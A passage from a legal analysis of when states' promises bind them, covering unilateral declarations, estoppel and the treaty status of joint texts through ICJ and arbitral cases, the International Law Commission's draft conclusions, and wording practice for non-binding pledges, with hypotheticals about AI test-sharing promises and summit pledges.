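Courts have continued to use the underlying doctrine since 2006. In 2018 the ICJ found that Chile's statements about Bolivia's wish for access to the Pacific had not obliged Chile to negotiate. In 2014 Eleanor Sharpston, an Advocate General who advised the European Union's highest court, relied on the law of unilateral acts to explain why an EU declaration granting fishing rights to Venezuelan boats was binding. The judges decided the case without taking up her argument. The Commission itself later applied the law of unilateral acts to some aspects of reservations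 to treaties, even though it had excluded reservations from the 2006 principles.

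## Estoppel: when another state has relied on the promise

The International Law Commission left estoppel out of its ten principles. Estoppel depends mainly on what another state did in response to a promise, whereas a declaration is binding only if the state making it intended to be bound. If a country has closed a laboratory because of a letter from a neighbouring country's minister, the fact that she only meant to be friendly may not help her country much.

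The two rules also protect different states. A government that makes a binding promise to the whole world owes it to every state, including those that took no notice. Estoppel protects only a state that relied on what another state told it and would be harmed if the other state went back on its word.

The word "estoppel" comes from English law, and some international lawyers prefer "preclusion". An older article, *Estoppel in International Law*, links the rule to the need for some stability and predictability in how states behave, and notes that lawyers often also base it on good faith.

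### Fifty years of silence about a map

The leading case concerns a state's silence rather than a promise. In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) and France agreed that Siam's frontier with Cambodia, then a French protectorate, would follow a mountain watershed. Siam could not adequately map the frontier itself, so it asked French officers to do it, and they finished eleven maps in 1907. One map placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, though Thailand later argued that the true watershed put it in Thailand. The map was not binding when it appeared, because the joint boundary commission had stopped work without approving it.

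Siam received fifty sets of the maps in 1908. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. In 1930 the prince visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag. Thailand's own survey of 1934–35 found that the map departed from the watershed, but two years later its survey department still mapped the temple as part of Cambodia. In 1947 Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about other stretches of the frontier, but not this one. It left several French notes about the temple unanswered, and did not question the map until 1958.

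The International Court of Justice (1962) awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. It held that Siam had accepted the map in 1908 by acquiescence, which is consent that a court infers from a state's silence when the circumstances called for a reaction. As a second ground, it held that even if Siam's acceptance was doubtful, Thailand's later conduct barred it from denying that acceptance. Thailand had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years, and France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance of the map.

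The Court did not explain how France or Cambodia would be worse off. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice tried to do so in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 1962). France had done very little to administer the remote site and had ignored the activities of local Thai officials, which was safe only if Thailand accepted the frontier. If Thailand could now withdraw its acceptance, years of French inactivity would count against Cambodia. Fitzmaurice therefore asked whether one state's words or conduct had changed the two states' *relative* positions, by making the relying state worse off or the other better off. He did not think the relying state had to take some new step.

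The Court's vice-president, Alfaro, took a broader view in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Alfaro*, writing that a state's previous acts or attitude bind it in litigation when they contradict its claims. This version of the rule does not mention reliance, so it would make estoppel much easier to prove, and governments would have to worry about every inconsistency in their records.

### Stricter conditions in 1969 and 1984

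Later judges did not follow Alfaro. In the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method set out in a 1958 convention. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. The two countries argued that West Germany had accepted the method anyway through its public statements and other conduct. The Court was reluctant to presume that a state that could have ratified a treaty, but had not, was bound by it in some other way. The argument could succeed only through estoppel, which required Denmark and the Netherlands to show that West Germany had clearly and consistently accepted the convention's rules and that, relying on this, they had changed position to their detriment or suffered some prejudice. The Court found no evidence of this.

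In 1984 a chamber of the Court considered who can make the representation. Canada had been issuing permits to explore for oil in the Gulf of Maine, treating a median line as the limit of its area. It relied partly on a 1965 letter about that line from Hoffman, an official at the US Bureau of Land Management. The chamber held that Canada could not treat his letter on a technical matter as the American government's position on an international boundary. The United States had also been slow to object, but the chamber thought a silence of a few years was too short to bind it. Thailand had been silent for fifty years. The ICJ's remark in the Rwandan case that "even certain officials" may bind a state in matters within their field probably would not have helped Canada, because international boundaries are outside a land bureau's field.

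The chamber also explained why acquiescence and estoppel are separate rules, although both derive from good faith and equity. Acquiescence binds a state because the other state may take its silence as consent. Estoppel in the strict sense also requires detriment. The same silence can support either argument, as it did in the Temple case, but a state that pleads acquiescence does not have to prove detriment.

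These conditions are hard to meet. According to JD Supra's *The Chagos Arbitration*, states have often pleaded estoppel since the Temple case but rarely succeeded.

### Britain's undertakings on the Chagos Islands

One of the few successful estoppel claims concerned promises that Britain made to Mauritius, then its colony. In 1965 Britain was preparing Mauritius for independence but wanted to keep the Chagos Archipelago, a group of Indian Ocean islands that it governed as part of Mauritius, so that the United States could build a military base there. In September, during a constitutional conference at Lancaster House in London, Mauritian ministers agreed in principle to give up the islands.

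In return Britain offered up to £3 million in compensation and undertook to return the islands to Mauritius when Britain no longer needed them for defence. It also undertook that Mauritius would keep its fishing rights there as far as practicable and would have the benefit of any oil or minerals found in or near the islands. British governments repeated these undertakings in the decades after Mauritius became independent in 1968.

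According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2015), the dispute began on 1 April 2010, when Britain established a marine protected area around the islands. Britain intended to end commercial fishing there, including by Mauritian boats. Mauritius began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, arguing that Britain had ignored Mauritius's rights under the undertakings. Britain replied that the undertakings were not legally binding because a government could not make a treaty with its own colony and because Britain had not meant to take on legal obligations.

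The arbitral tribunal accepted that the bargain of 1965 was not an international agreement when the ministers made it. It thought that Mauritius's independence had turned the bargain into one. That reasoning is open to doubt. In a 2019 advisory opinion on the islands, the ICJ said that one could not speak of an international agreement when one party was under the other's authority. But the tribunal also relied on what Britain had said since 1968, when the two states were legally equals, and here it turned to estoppel. It required four elements:

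1. The state made clear and consistent representations, by word, conduct or silence.
2. It made them through someone with authority to speak for it on the matter.
3. The representations induced the other state to act to its detriment, to suffer a prejudice or to confer a benefit on the state that made them.
4. The other state was entitled to rely on them.

Both sides in the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to negotiate access* (2018), a dispute between Bolivia and Chile, accepted these elements.

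The British undertakings easily met the first two, because successive governments had repeated them for more than forty years. Detriment was harder to show, since Mauritius had not spent money in reliance on them. According to a comment in the Cambridge International Law Journal, the tribunal counted lost opportunities as detriment, because without the undertakings Mauritius could have asserted its sovereignty over the islands more aggressively.

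This is a generous view of detriment. Nobody can know what Mauritius would have achieved by pressing harder, and governments often keep quiet for reasons unrelated to a promise. Still, the finding seems fair on these facts. Britain had sought the Mauritian ministers' consent and offered the undertakings in return, so it could hardly deny that Mauritius had given something up.

Britain's main defence concerned the fourth element. It could argue that Mauritius had no right to rely on Britain's word if it had never intended to be legally bound. The tribunal disagreed. As the Cambridge International Law Journal comment explains, it thought a representation did not have to be a binding unilateral act, since requiring one would blur the distinction between two separate sources of obligation. Less formal and more ambiguous statements could be enough if one state had repeated them and the other had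 relied on them. A state that can prove a binding declaration does not need estoppel. The tribunal saw estoppel as useful mainly in a "grey area", where it is unclear whether the speaker originally meant to create a legal duty.

The tribunal concluded that Britain could not deny being bound by the undertakings. It held unanimously that Britain had breached the convention by creating the protected area without proper regard for Mauritius's rights. It did not decide which state had sovereignty over the islands. Appleby (2015), in *The Chagos marine protected arbitration*, called the case "a battle of four losers" and read the award as using estoppel to require Britain to fulfil its obligations.

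The article *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* argues that few people in 1982, when states adopted the convention, would have predicted that a law of the sea tribunal would find a colonial-era undertaking legally binding. That criticism is mainly about how far the tribunal stretched its jurisdiction. The reasoning on estoppel matters more for a government that makes political promises, because repeating a vague assurance for decades can make it harder to disown, even if no official ever meant it to be legally binding.

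### Bolivia's century of Chilean statements

Three years later Bolivia tried to use Chile's statements in a similar way. It had lost its coast to Chile in the War of the Pacific in the nineteenth century, and the two countries had discussed access to the sea on and off ever since. Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Chile had to negotiate an agreement granting Bolivia "fully sovereign access" to the Pacific. The Court rejected the claim by twelve votes to three.

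Bolivia first argued that the two states had made agreements to negotiate. It relied on minutes of a meeting in 1920, in which Chile said it was willing to seek an outlet to the sea for Bolivia. But the same minutes record Bolivia's foreign minister saying that the declarations created no rights or obligations. In 1950 the two governments exchanged notes about opening direct negotiations. States that make a treaty this way normally send each other identical texts, but these notes differed on the central point. In 1975 the presidents of both countries signed a declaration at Charaña, which the Court said could have been a treaty if they had intended one. They wrote of "fraternity and cordiality" and promised to continue the dialogue on issues such as Bolivia's landlocked situation, but did not specifically mention sovereign access. In 1977 their foreign ministers reaffirmed the need to continue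 negotiations on giving Bolivia free and sovereign access to the Pacific, but mentioned no obligation to do so. A 2006 agenda listed only the "maritime issue".

Bolivia then argued that the Chilean statements were binding as unilateral declarations. The speakers included presidents and foreign ministers, who had the authority to bind Chile. In 1951 President Videla had expressed willingness to "give an ear to any Bolivian proposal", and in 1979 a Chilean representative told the Organization of American States that Chile had always been willing to negotiate. The Court applied its 1974 test and found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had not accepted an obligation to do so, and that nothing in the circumstances suggested it intended to bind itself.

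The argument that Chile had acquiesced by staying silent failed because Bolivia had said nothing that required an answer. When Bolivia signed the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1984, it referred to negotiations on restoring its access to the Pacific, but it did not claim that Chile was legally obliged to hold them.

The International Court of Justice rejected Bolivia's estoppel argument in a few lines, for two reasons. Chile had repeatedly represented that it was willing to negotiate, but this did not indicate an obligation to do so. Bolivia had also failed to show that it had changed its position in reliance on what Chile said, either to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. Bolivia did have one possible example of reliance. Elsewhere in its case, it argued that it had restored diplomatic relations with Chile in 1975 because Chile agreed to negotiate. The Court did not discuss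 whether this had benefited Chile. Even if it had, Bolivia would have had difficulty showing that Chile had gone back on its word, because Chile did then negotiate and offered Bolivia a strip of coast in exchange for territory.

Bolivia also invoked a doctrine of legitimate expectations, which would have protected its expectations without proof that it had acted on them. Chile objected that Bolivia was trying to avoid the requirement of detrimental reliance. The Court noted that tribunals use the doctrine when they apply treaty clauses on fair and equitable treatment in disputes between foreign investors and states. It held that this did not establish such a principle in general international law.

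Finally, Bolivia argued that all this material together might create an obligation even if no part of it did so alone. Chile answered that "the whole is not greater than the sum of the parts", and the Court agreed that several failed legal arguments do not make a successful one. In a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2018), Judge ad hoc Yves Daudet objected to "excessive formalism" and discussed the effect of such an accumulation. The 1974 judgments give his objection some support, since the Court treated several French statements as a whole. But France made those statements about a single decision over four months, while Chile's came from very different governments over a century and never went beyond a willingness to talk.

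This also explains why Mauritius succeeded where Bolivia did not. Britain had repeatedly said what would happen to the islands, the fish and the oil, whereas Chile had said only that it was open to discussion. A state can say it is willing to hold discussions and later withdraw from them without contradicting itself.

### Whether estoppel creates a duty

English lawyers say that estoppel is a shield and not a sword, meaning that a defendant can use it to block a claim, but a claimant normally needs another legal basis for its claim. International lawyers disagree about whether this limit also applies between states.

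Bolivia told the International Court of Justice that estoppel did not depend on consent, and that its purpose was to provide a basis for obligations "other than the intention to be bound". Chile replied that estoppel applies only when it is uncertain whether a state meant to bind itself. If the state clearly did not, Chile argued, another state's reliance cannot make up for the missing intention. The Court did not have to choose between these views, because Bolivia could not prove the elements of estoppel.

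Bolivia's view is attractive because a state can do serious harm by encouraging another to depend on it, whatever it privately intended. But the view is hard to reconcile with the care courts take over unilateral declarations. The ICJ held that an interview did not bind Mali because the court found no intention to be bound. If reliance alone could create a duty, Burkina Faso would only have needed to show that it had acted on the interview.

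In his opinion in the Temple case, Fitzmaurice took a position between the two. He wrote that if a court can establish that a state accepted an obligation, it does not need estoppel, because the state is simply bound. Estoppel is useful when the state may not have accepted the obligation but its conduct bars it from saying so, even though that is "what might in fact be true". On this view, estoppel does not create a duty, but a court that refuses to hear the state's denial must decide the case as if the duty existed.

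The Chagos award fits this account well. The tribunal stopped Britain from denying that its undertakings were binding, and then treated them as binding. Mauritius was the claimant, so in practice it used estoppel to advance its own claim. But it could also rely on a treaty, the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which required Britain to have regard for its rights. The award is therefore weaker authority for a state that can point only to a broken promise and its own losses.

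Fitzmaurice's account seems the best of the three because it protects a state that relied on an ambiguous promise without giving a legal claim to every state whose hopes were disappointed. It also gives governments a reason to state clearly from the start that they are not accepting a legal duty.

### The neighbour that closed its laboratory

Suppose the minister who promised AI test results to a small neighbour is the foreign minister. She writes that for the next ten years her country will send the neighbour the full results of every safety test it runs on a large AI model, within thirty days of each test. A year later her prime minister repeats the promise on a visit. The neighbour then closes its own testing programme and dismisses its forty staff. In the third year a new government withdraws the promise with immediate effect.

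The first element is a clear and consistent representation. In her letter, the minister specified what the country would send, to whom, how soon and for how long, and the prime minister repeated the promise without changing it. If the minister had written that her government was "willing to explore" sharing results, the neighbour would be in Bolivia's position. The neighbour's case would also be weaker if the country had sent results for only some models from the beginning, because the neighbour would have known that it could not count on receiving them all.

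Authority is easy to establish, because a foreign minister and a prime minister can both speak for their country. It would be much less certain if only the head of the country's testing institute had made the promise. That official may have authority to arrange the exchange of technical reports, but a ten-year commitment looks more like a matter for the government, and the neighbour would have been wise to ask a minister to confirm it.

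The third element would probably cause the most argument. The neighbour has clearly suffered a loss, since it has no test results and would need time and money to hire new staff and rebuild the programme. But it must also show that the promise induced the closure. Cabinet minutes that give the promised results as the reason would be strong evidence. If the minutes show that the finance ministry had already decided to cut the programme, the neighbour would have lost its laboratory anyway.

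Finally, the neighbour must have been entitled to rely on the promise. The country will argue that sharing test results was a political gesture, and that no sensible government gives up its only means of checking AI models because of a letter. After the Chagos award, the lack of a clear intention to be legally bound does not by itself defeat the claim. The neighbour's case would be much stronger if it had written to explain its plan before the closure and the minister had replied that the results would keep coming. A condition in the original letter making the exchange "subject to annual budget approval" would weaken the case just as much, because the neighbour would then have accepted the risk that the money might run out.

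If all four elements are present, the neighbour has a good case that the country may not deny its promise. What it could obtain depends on whether estoppel can be the basis of a claim or only a defence, which lawyers dispute. Suppose a treaty requires each state to test AI models before exporting them to the other, and the two had agreed to use the country's results for both. If the country now accuses the neighbour of exporting untested models, the neighbour can use estoppel as a defence, at least for the period before it could reasonably have started testing again. Lawyers on either side of the dispute could accept that. It is much less certain that the neighbour could sue for seven more years of results without a treaty to rely on, even if it found a court able to hear the case.

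The country could have reduced the risk by giving notice. If it had announced that the results would stop in eighteen months, and the neighbour could have reopened its laboratory in that time, the neighbour would have avoided most of the detriment, though not the cost of reopening. If the letter was also a binding unilateral declaration, the neighbour's reliance would count separately against revoking it. A third state that merely welcomed the exchange could not plead estoppel. A state that read about the letter in a newspaper and closed its own laboratory probably could not either, because the minister had promised it nothing.

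## When a joint text is a legal agreement

Governments have made most of their AI summit pledges in joint texts. Such a text may be a treaty even if it is called something else, so the first step in deciding whether a pledge binds a state is to determine whether the whole document is a treaty. If it is, then under the ordinary law of treaties it binds every state that accepted it, and there is no need to establish a unilateral promise or detrimental reliance.

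A document's name does little to determine whether it is a legal agreement. The ICJ has held that a set of minutes and a memorandum were treaties, and that a document headed "Convention" was not. The court judges whether the states intended to be legally bound from the terms of the text, the circumstances in which they drew it up and sometimes their later behaviour.

### A communiqué about the Aegean Sea

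On 31 May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels. Their countries disagreed about rights to the Aegean seabed, among other things. They gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled, announcing that they had "decided" to have their problems resolved peacefully, by the ICJ for the Aegean continental shelf and by negotiation for the rest. In August 1976 Greece brought a case on its own and cited the communiqué as one proof that Turkey had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Turkey stayed away from the hearings. It had argued that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law and that, even if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it.

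In its 1978 judgment the Court rejected the first of these points. It knew of no rule that prevented a joint communiqué from being an agreement to go to court. Whether this one was such an agreement depended on the kind of transaction the two leaders had made, so the judges read the communiqué together with the diplomacy around it. Early in 1975 Greece had proposed taking the dispute to The Hague. Turkey had answered favourably in principle but wanted talks first. Both governments had spoken of submitting the case jointly, under a special agreement that their officials still had to draft. Their foreign ministers had discussed a draft in Rome two weeks before the Brussels meeting. Nothing indicated that Turkey's prime minister had then abandoned the plan for a joint submission and agreed that either state could sue alone. The Court found, by twelve votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction.

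The Court held only that the communiqué was not an immediate and unconditional commitment to let one state bring the case. It did not call the text legally worthless, and it left the two governments to consider what effect to give it in their further talks. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, cites the case as an example of the Court taking care to preserve the role of an agreement it considered non-binding.

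### Minutes signed in Doha

Qatar and Bahrain disputed the Hawar Islands, two shoals and their maritime boundary, and King Fahd of Saudi Arabia was mediating. In 1987 both rulers accepted the king's proposal to refer the dispute to the ICJ, but they could not agree on the question to put to it. On 25 December 1990, during a Gulf summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of the three states signed short minutes that reaffirmed what the two sides had agreed earlier and gave the king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, "the parties" could submit the matter to the Court. Qatar did so alone in July 1991.

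Bahrain argued that the minutes were only the record of a meeting. Its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was committing Bahrain to a legally binding agreement. He said that Bahrain's constitution required legislation before a treaty about territory could take effect, and that he had been prepared to sign only a statement recording a political understanding.

This did not help Bahrain, because the Court held in 1994 that the ministers had listed commitments their governments accepted, some of which applied at once, rather than only summarising a discussion and noting where they agreed or differed. The Court therefore saw no need to consider what either minister had intended. Bahrain's minister had signed such a text and could not say later that he had meant to agree only to a political understanding. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before registering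 the minutes with the UN, but the Court replied that late registration does not make an agreement less valid.

The two states then argued whether the Arabic words for "the parties" meant both together or each separately. In 1995 the Court decided, by ten votes to five, that either could bring the case alone.

The Court accepted in principle that intention decides whether a text is a treaty, but declined to consider what Bahrain's minister had intended when he signed the minutes. These positions are consistent only if intention means what a reader can infer from the text and its setting, which is close to the approach Franck recommended for unilateral statements. The minister could have protected his country by adding a sentence to the minutes saying that they were not legally binding. Likewise, a minister who signs a list of commitments at the end of a summit cannot rely on a private belief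 that they are political rather than legal.

### A memorandum between Kenya and Somalia

In April 2009 Kenya and Somalia were both preparing claims to the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles from their coasts. The UN commission that examines such claims does not consider one in a disputed area unless the states concerned consent. Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's planning minister therefore signed a "Memorandum of Understanding" in which each government agreed not to object to the other's claim. The memorandum entered into force on signature, as its last paragraph provided. That August, Somalia's transitional parliament voted against ratifying it.

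Five years later Somalia asked the ICJ to draw the maritime boundary. In response, Kenya cited another paragraph of the memorandum, under which the two states were to agree on their boundary after the commission had made its recommendations. Kenya had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes that the parties had not agreed to settle in some other way, and it argued that this paragraph was an agreement to settle the boundary dispute in another way. Its argument depended on the memorandum being a treaty, which Somalia denied.

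The Court sided with Kenya on this point in 2017. The memorandum was a written agreement between two states on matters governed by international law, and its clause on entry into force suggested that it was meant to bind. Kenya had registered it with the UN in June 2009, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. The vote in Somalia's parliament made no difference. The prime minister had authorised the planning minister in writing to sign, the memorandum did not require ratification, and Kenya had no reason to doubt that the minister's signature was enough.

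Kenya still lost, because the judges read the paragraph on the boundary as an expectation that the two states would try to negotiate once the commission had finished, not as a promise to use negotiation instead of the Court. They went on to hear the case and drew the boundary in 2021. A text can therefore be a treaty yet require much less than one of its parties hoped. A court that decided a summit declaration on AI was legally binding would still have to find something definite in it that a state had failed to do.

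### The convention that was not one

The dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea concerned three tiny uninhabited islands, the sea around them and the land border. Gabon relied on a document it called the Bata Convention, which it said the two presidents had signed on 12 September 1974 in Bata, a city in Equatorial Guinea. Nobody could produce an original, and Gabon blamed the climate and a shortage of trained archivists. Equatorial Guinea's president complained to the UN that in thirty years of negotiations Gabon had not mentioned the document until May 2003, when it produced a poor photocopy.

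The International Court of Justice (2025) did not decide whether the document was authentic. It assumed that the presidents had signed a text in Bata and that the copies reproduced it, and asked whether that text was a treaty. The Court examined the terms, the circumstances and the parties' later conduct in turn, according to its summary of the judgment, *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025).

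Most of the terms suggested that the document was a treaty. The preamble gave the aim as "definitively establishing" the two countries' boundaries, and separate articles ceded territory, recognised sovereignty and set out the course of the maritime boundary. But article 7 and a note at the end seemed to make the most important undertakings depend on future agreements. The circumstances did not settle the question, because the judges had no record of the meeting, no drafts, and only references to a final communiqué whose full text neither side produced. Letters by French and Spanish officials showed only that people at the time were unsure whether the document was a treaty or a draft of one.

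The conduct of the two states decided the matter. They never carried out the document's terms or took the further steps it called for. Between 1979 and 2003 they held several rounds of talks on the questions it had supposedly settled, and neither invoked it. In 1999 Equatorial Guinea issued a decree that used the islands to draw its maritime boundary. Gabon protested that September and asserted its own sovereignty, but did not mention the document, which would have been its best argument. The International Court of Justice (2025) found "compelling indications" that neither state had considered the document a treaty, and held by fourteen votes to one that it did not have the force of law between them.

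Gabon had registered the document with the UN in 2004, thirty years after the meeting. When Equatorial Guinea objected, a UN legal official explained that registration "does not confer on the instrument the status of a treaty" if it does not already have that status. Kenya's registration had carried some weight because it came about two months after the signing and Somalia did not object for years. Gabon registered its document after the dispute over it had begun, and Equatorial Guinea objected within days.

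Gabon argued, correctly, that a treaty does not cease to exist because governments fail to mention it or even forget it. But the Court was using the later conduct as evidence of whether there had ever been a treaty. Behaviour in 1999 is weak evidence of what two presidents wanted in 1974, but it was persuasive here because the text was ambiguous, both states had behaved in the same way, and Gabon had ignored the document even when citing it would have served its interests. Bahrain, by contrast, had a much clearer text against it and offered mainly its own minister's account of what he had meant.

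### The Commission's draft conclusions

These judgments are the main material for the International Law Commission's project on non-legally binding international agreements. Forteau, the Special Rapporteur, surveyed the case law in his second report, along with government practice and scholars' views. About 50 delegations commented on the project at the UN General Assembly in October 2024, and according to Forteau, they agreed that the outcome should not be prescriptive. Israel wanted a report with no conclusions or guidelines, and Malaysia opposed even a list of model clauses, because standard wording could limit states' flexibility.

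Forteau proposed six draft conclusions in that report, but the UN's funding crisis shortened the Commission's 2025 session and the members did not debate them until 2026. Santalova recounts that Forteau used the delay to write a third report, which covered governments' comments and the Gabon judgment and made initial observations on the legal implications of non-binding agreements. The drafting committee merged the six proposals into five and presented them on 5 June 2026. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) records that the Commission then provisionally adopted all five, with commentaries, in its annual report.

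Under draft conclusion 4, whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on whether its participants intended to be bound. The participants may state their intention expressly. If they do not, a lawyer can establish it from other elements, which "are assessed as a whole". Each agreement needs its own assessment. Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, gave the Kenyan memorandum as an example of why a label is not enough to determine whether an agreement is binding.

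The elements are assessed as a whole, so no single one settles the question. The Doha minutes were a treaty despite their unpromising title, while the Bata document was not, even though it had a treaty's title and several of a treaty's usual provisions. According to Santalova, one member, Charles Jalloh, stressed that these elements are only evidence of intention, not further conditions to be met alongside it. A document that lacks a signature or a clause on entry into force is therefore less likely to be a treaty, but it can still be one.

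The committee changed "any intention" in Forteau's draft to "an intention" to make clear that it meant one intention common to all the participants. That is hard to apply if they disagreed from the start. Suppose nineteen governments at a summit regard a declaration as political, while the twentieth sincerely believes it is a treaty. Under the committee's wording, there is no common intention and therefore no treaty. But in the Doha case, Bahrain also claimed not to share Qatar's intention, and the Court held it to the text it had signed. The two approaches are compatible if the common intention is the one the text expresses, though the draft conclusion does not make this explicit. Fife accepted that it might not always be possible to establish a common intention.

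Members of the International Law Commission also differed about how much to rely on the Gabon judgment. The Commission recorded in 2025 that some thought it supported Forteau's emphasis on intention. Others, including Fife, urged caution because the central question in that case was whether the presidents had signed a treaty or only a draft. Their caution is sensible, because two governments that sign a draft probably expect to make a treaty later. Governments that issue a summit declaration often have no such plan, so a judge could not test their intentions by asking whether they later concluded a treaty.

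### A clause that denies legal force

None of the texts in these four cases contained a statement that it was not legally binding. Many modern texts do, and under draft conclusion 5 such an express indication is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention.

Forteau had proposed a firmer rule, under which an express indication by all the parties that their agreement was or was not binding would have been sufficient, without qualification. Governments and most members of the Commission wanted to give such a clause great weight without making it decisive in every case. The committee also narrowed the conclusion to clauses that deny legal force, because these are so common in current practice.

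The word "normally" allows for texts that contradict themselves. In one example the members discussed, an agreement has one clause denying that it is binding and another sending disputes to a court or tribunal. The second clause makes little sense if the agreement creates no legal duties to dispute. Some members feared that without the word "normally", states would be free to write a treaty in every other respect and make it non-binding with one line. Santalova also mentions that some contradictions arise simply because people who are not lawyers draft many of these agreements.

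The members could not agree on whether a text with such a clause should be presumed non-binding. Some objected that a presumption would not fit with draft conclusion 4, under which a lawyer considers all the elements together, and some disliked presumptions in general. Opponents also worried that people would infer the reverse, that an agreement without the clause must be binding. Fife announced that the commentary would explain why there is no presumption and how much weight the clause should have.

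The difference would usually be hard to notice. If a clause is normally sufficient, a state that wants to enforce the text has to explain why its case is not normal, and it would have to do much the same to rebut a presumption. The difference could matter when the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced, because a judge who started from a presumption would then have to find the text non-binding.

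A text can also be binding in part. Two codes of conduct against piracy and other crimes at sea, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, each state that they are not legally binding except for one provision, on mutual assistance in the Yaoundé code and on consultations in the Jeddah text. In his third report, Forteau took the view that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty. When these examples were put to him during the debate, he said he would deal with such exceptional cases in the commentary.

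The Commission left two large subjects for its 2027 session, which opens in Geneva on 26 April. The first is the list of elements that a lawyer should consider when there is no express clause. Draft conclusion 4 has a blank where the references to that list will go, so for now lawyers have to rely on the judgments themselves. The second is the legal implications of non-binding agreements, including the disputed role of estoppel and good faith. The question of whether a text was a treaty or a non-binding agreement also arose in an arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom about their asylum partnership, and the tribunal issued its award while the Commission's members were debating these drafts.

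### One state's promise inside a joint text

Even if a summit text is plainly not a treaty, one of the participants may have made a binding unilateral declaration in it. The Commission's draft conclusions do not address this possibility, because Forteau left unilateral acts out of the project, and none of the four judgments decides the question.

Some existing law suggests that a state's promise in a joint text can bind it as a unilateral declaration. Such a declaration can take any form, so a promise does not lose its effect merely because it appears alongside other governments' statements. In 1974 the Court held that a public promise can bind even when a state makes it outside international negotiations, which implies that a promise made during negotiations can bind too. The Commission's definition describes an agreement that "as such" creates no obligations, which leaves open the possibility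 that one participant's own undertaking could be separate from the agreement and binding. Laos's 1962 declaration of neutrality is a partial precedent, but other countries gave undertakings in return, so it is a poor example of a promise that binds without an agreement.

The main argument against reading a joint text as a set of binding declarations comes from the case about Mali's frontier. The chamber of the Court thought that the two states could have bound themselves by a formal agreement and had not, so they probably did not mean to be bound by one president's remark. That reasoning applies with more force to governments that negotiated a text together. They could have written a treaty if they had wanted legal duties, so it would be odd to find that they had made twenty binding declarations instead.

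Reciprocity is a further difficulty. A government usually accepts a line in a joint text because the others accept it too. If that line were a unilateral declaration, the government might remain bound after every other participant had abandoned the policy. The wording is also a compromise, so a phrase such as "we commit to" may not precisely express any one state's will. Since courts also interpret unilateral declarations restrictively, a judge would have good reason to find no promise.

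In Bolivia's case against Chile, the Court considered the argument about unilateral declarations separately from the one about agreements. It rejected both for essentially the same reason, that Chile had not shown an intention to accept a legal duty. If a state did not intend to be bound by a statement, calling the statement a unilateral declaration instead of an agreement does not make it binding.

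The case against treating a joint text as a unilateral declaration seems much stronger where all the participants share the wording, and weaker where each state speaks for itself. For example, a communiqué might have an annex of national pledges in which one minister writes, "From 1 January our country will not allow the release of any untested AI model, whatever other states decide." This promise comes from one identifiable state, is specific and does not depend on what others do. If no clause denied the communiqué legal force, a court could reasonably treat the pledge as a unilateral declaration. A clause covering both the communiqué and its annexes would normally prevent this. It would also make it difficult for a neighbour claiming estoppel to show that it was entitled to rely on the pledge.

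The minister could still undo that protection. If she repeated the pledge to the UN General Assembly as an obligation her country accepted, that would be a new statement, which the clause in the communiqué would not cover. A vaguer repetition would be harder to judge. The Court read the French statements of 1974 as a whole and treated the embassy's qualification, "in the normal course of events", as dropped once later speakers left it out. A state that wanted to enforce the minister's pledge would cite that precedent. Her government's lawyers would answer that the embassy's qualification was a loose phrase in a diplomatic note, whereas the communiqué expressly denies legal force, and that she did not need to repeat this denial every time she mentioned the pledge.

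## How states word pledges to avoid legal duties

Several governments have written rules for officials who want to put a promise on paper without creating a legal duty. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, published its rules in *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), where "MOU" means memorandum of understanding. American officials follow the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. The legal committee of the Organization of American States (OAS) also has guidelines, which its rapporteur, Hollis, presented in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (2020).

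All three deal with texts that two or more states make together. Officials who follow their advice can usually avoid making a treaty, but some of the recommended devices do not prevent a unilateral declaration or a claim of estoppel.

### The vocabulary

Careful wording matters partly because lawyers use two tests to decide whether a text is a treaty. Hollis calls them the intent test, based on what the governments wanted, and the objective test, based mainly on what they wrote. In the South China Sea arbitration, the tribunal found a text political even though it contained "undertake" and "agree", because the states had described it as a political document. The ICJ, by contrast, held Bahrain to the words of the Doha minutes. Since a government cannot know which test a future judge will use, Hollis advises it to make the words match the intention.

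British practice appears in Hill (2024), *'Good' or 'bad' practices*, a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry. The three sets of advice overlap a good deal:

| Treaty wording | Hill (British practice) | US State Department | Hollis (OAS guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | will | should, intend to, expect to | should, seek, intend, expect |
| agree, undertake | accept, decide, carry out | avoid both | accept, understand, carry out |
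| parties | participants | participants | participants |
| enter into force | come into effect or operation | come into operation | come into effect or operation |
| texts equally authentic | texts equally valid | leave this out | texts equally valid |

These substitutions work because states reserve the words in the first column for treaties. The US government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a submission to the International Law Commission, explains that "agree" and "agreement" are among the few tools states have for distinguishing treaties from non-binding texts. The United States therefore objects to the phrase "non-binding agreement" and asked the Commission to drop it from the title of its project. Hollis uses "agreement" for both kinds of text, because the participants in both consent to some commitment about the future.

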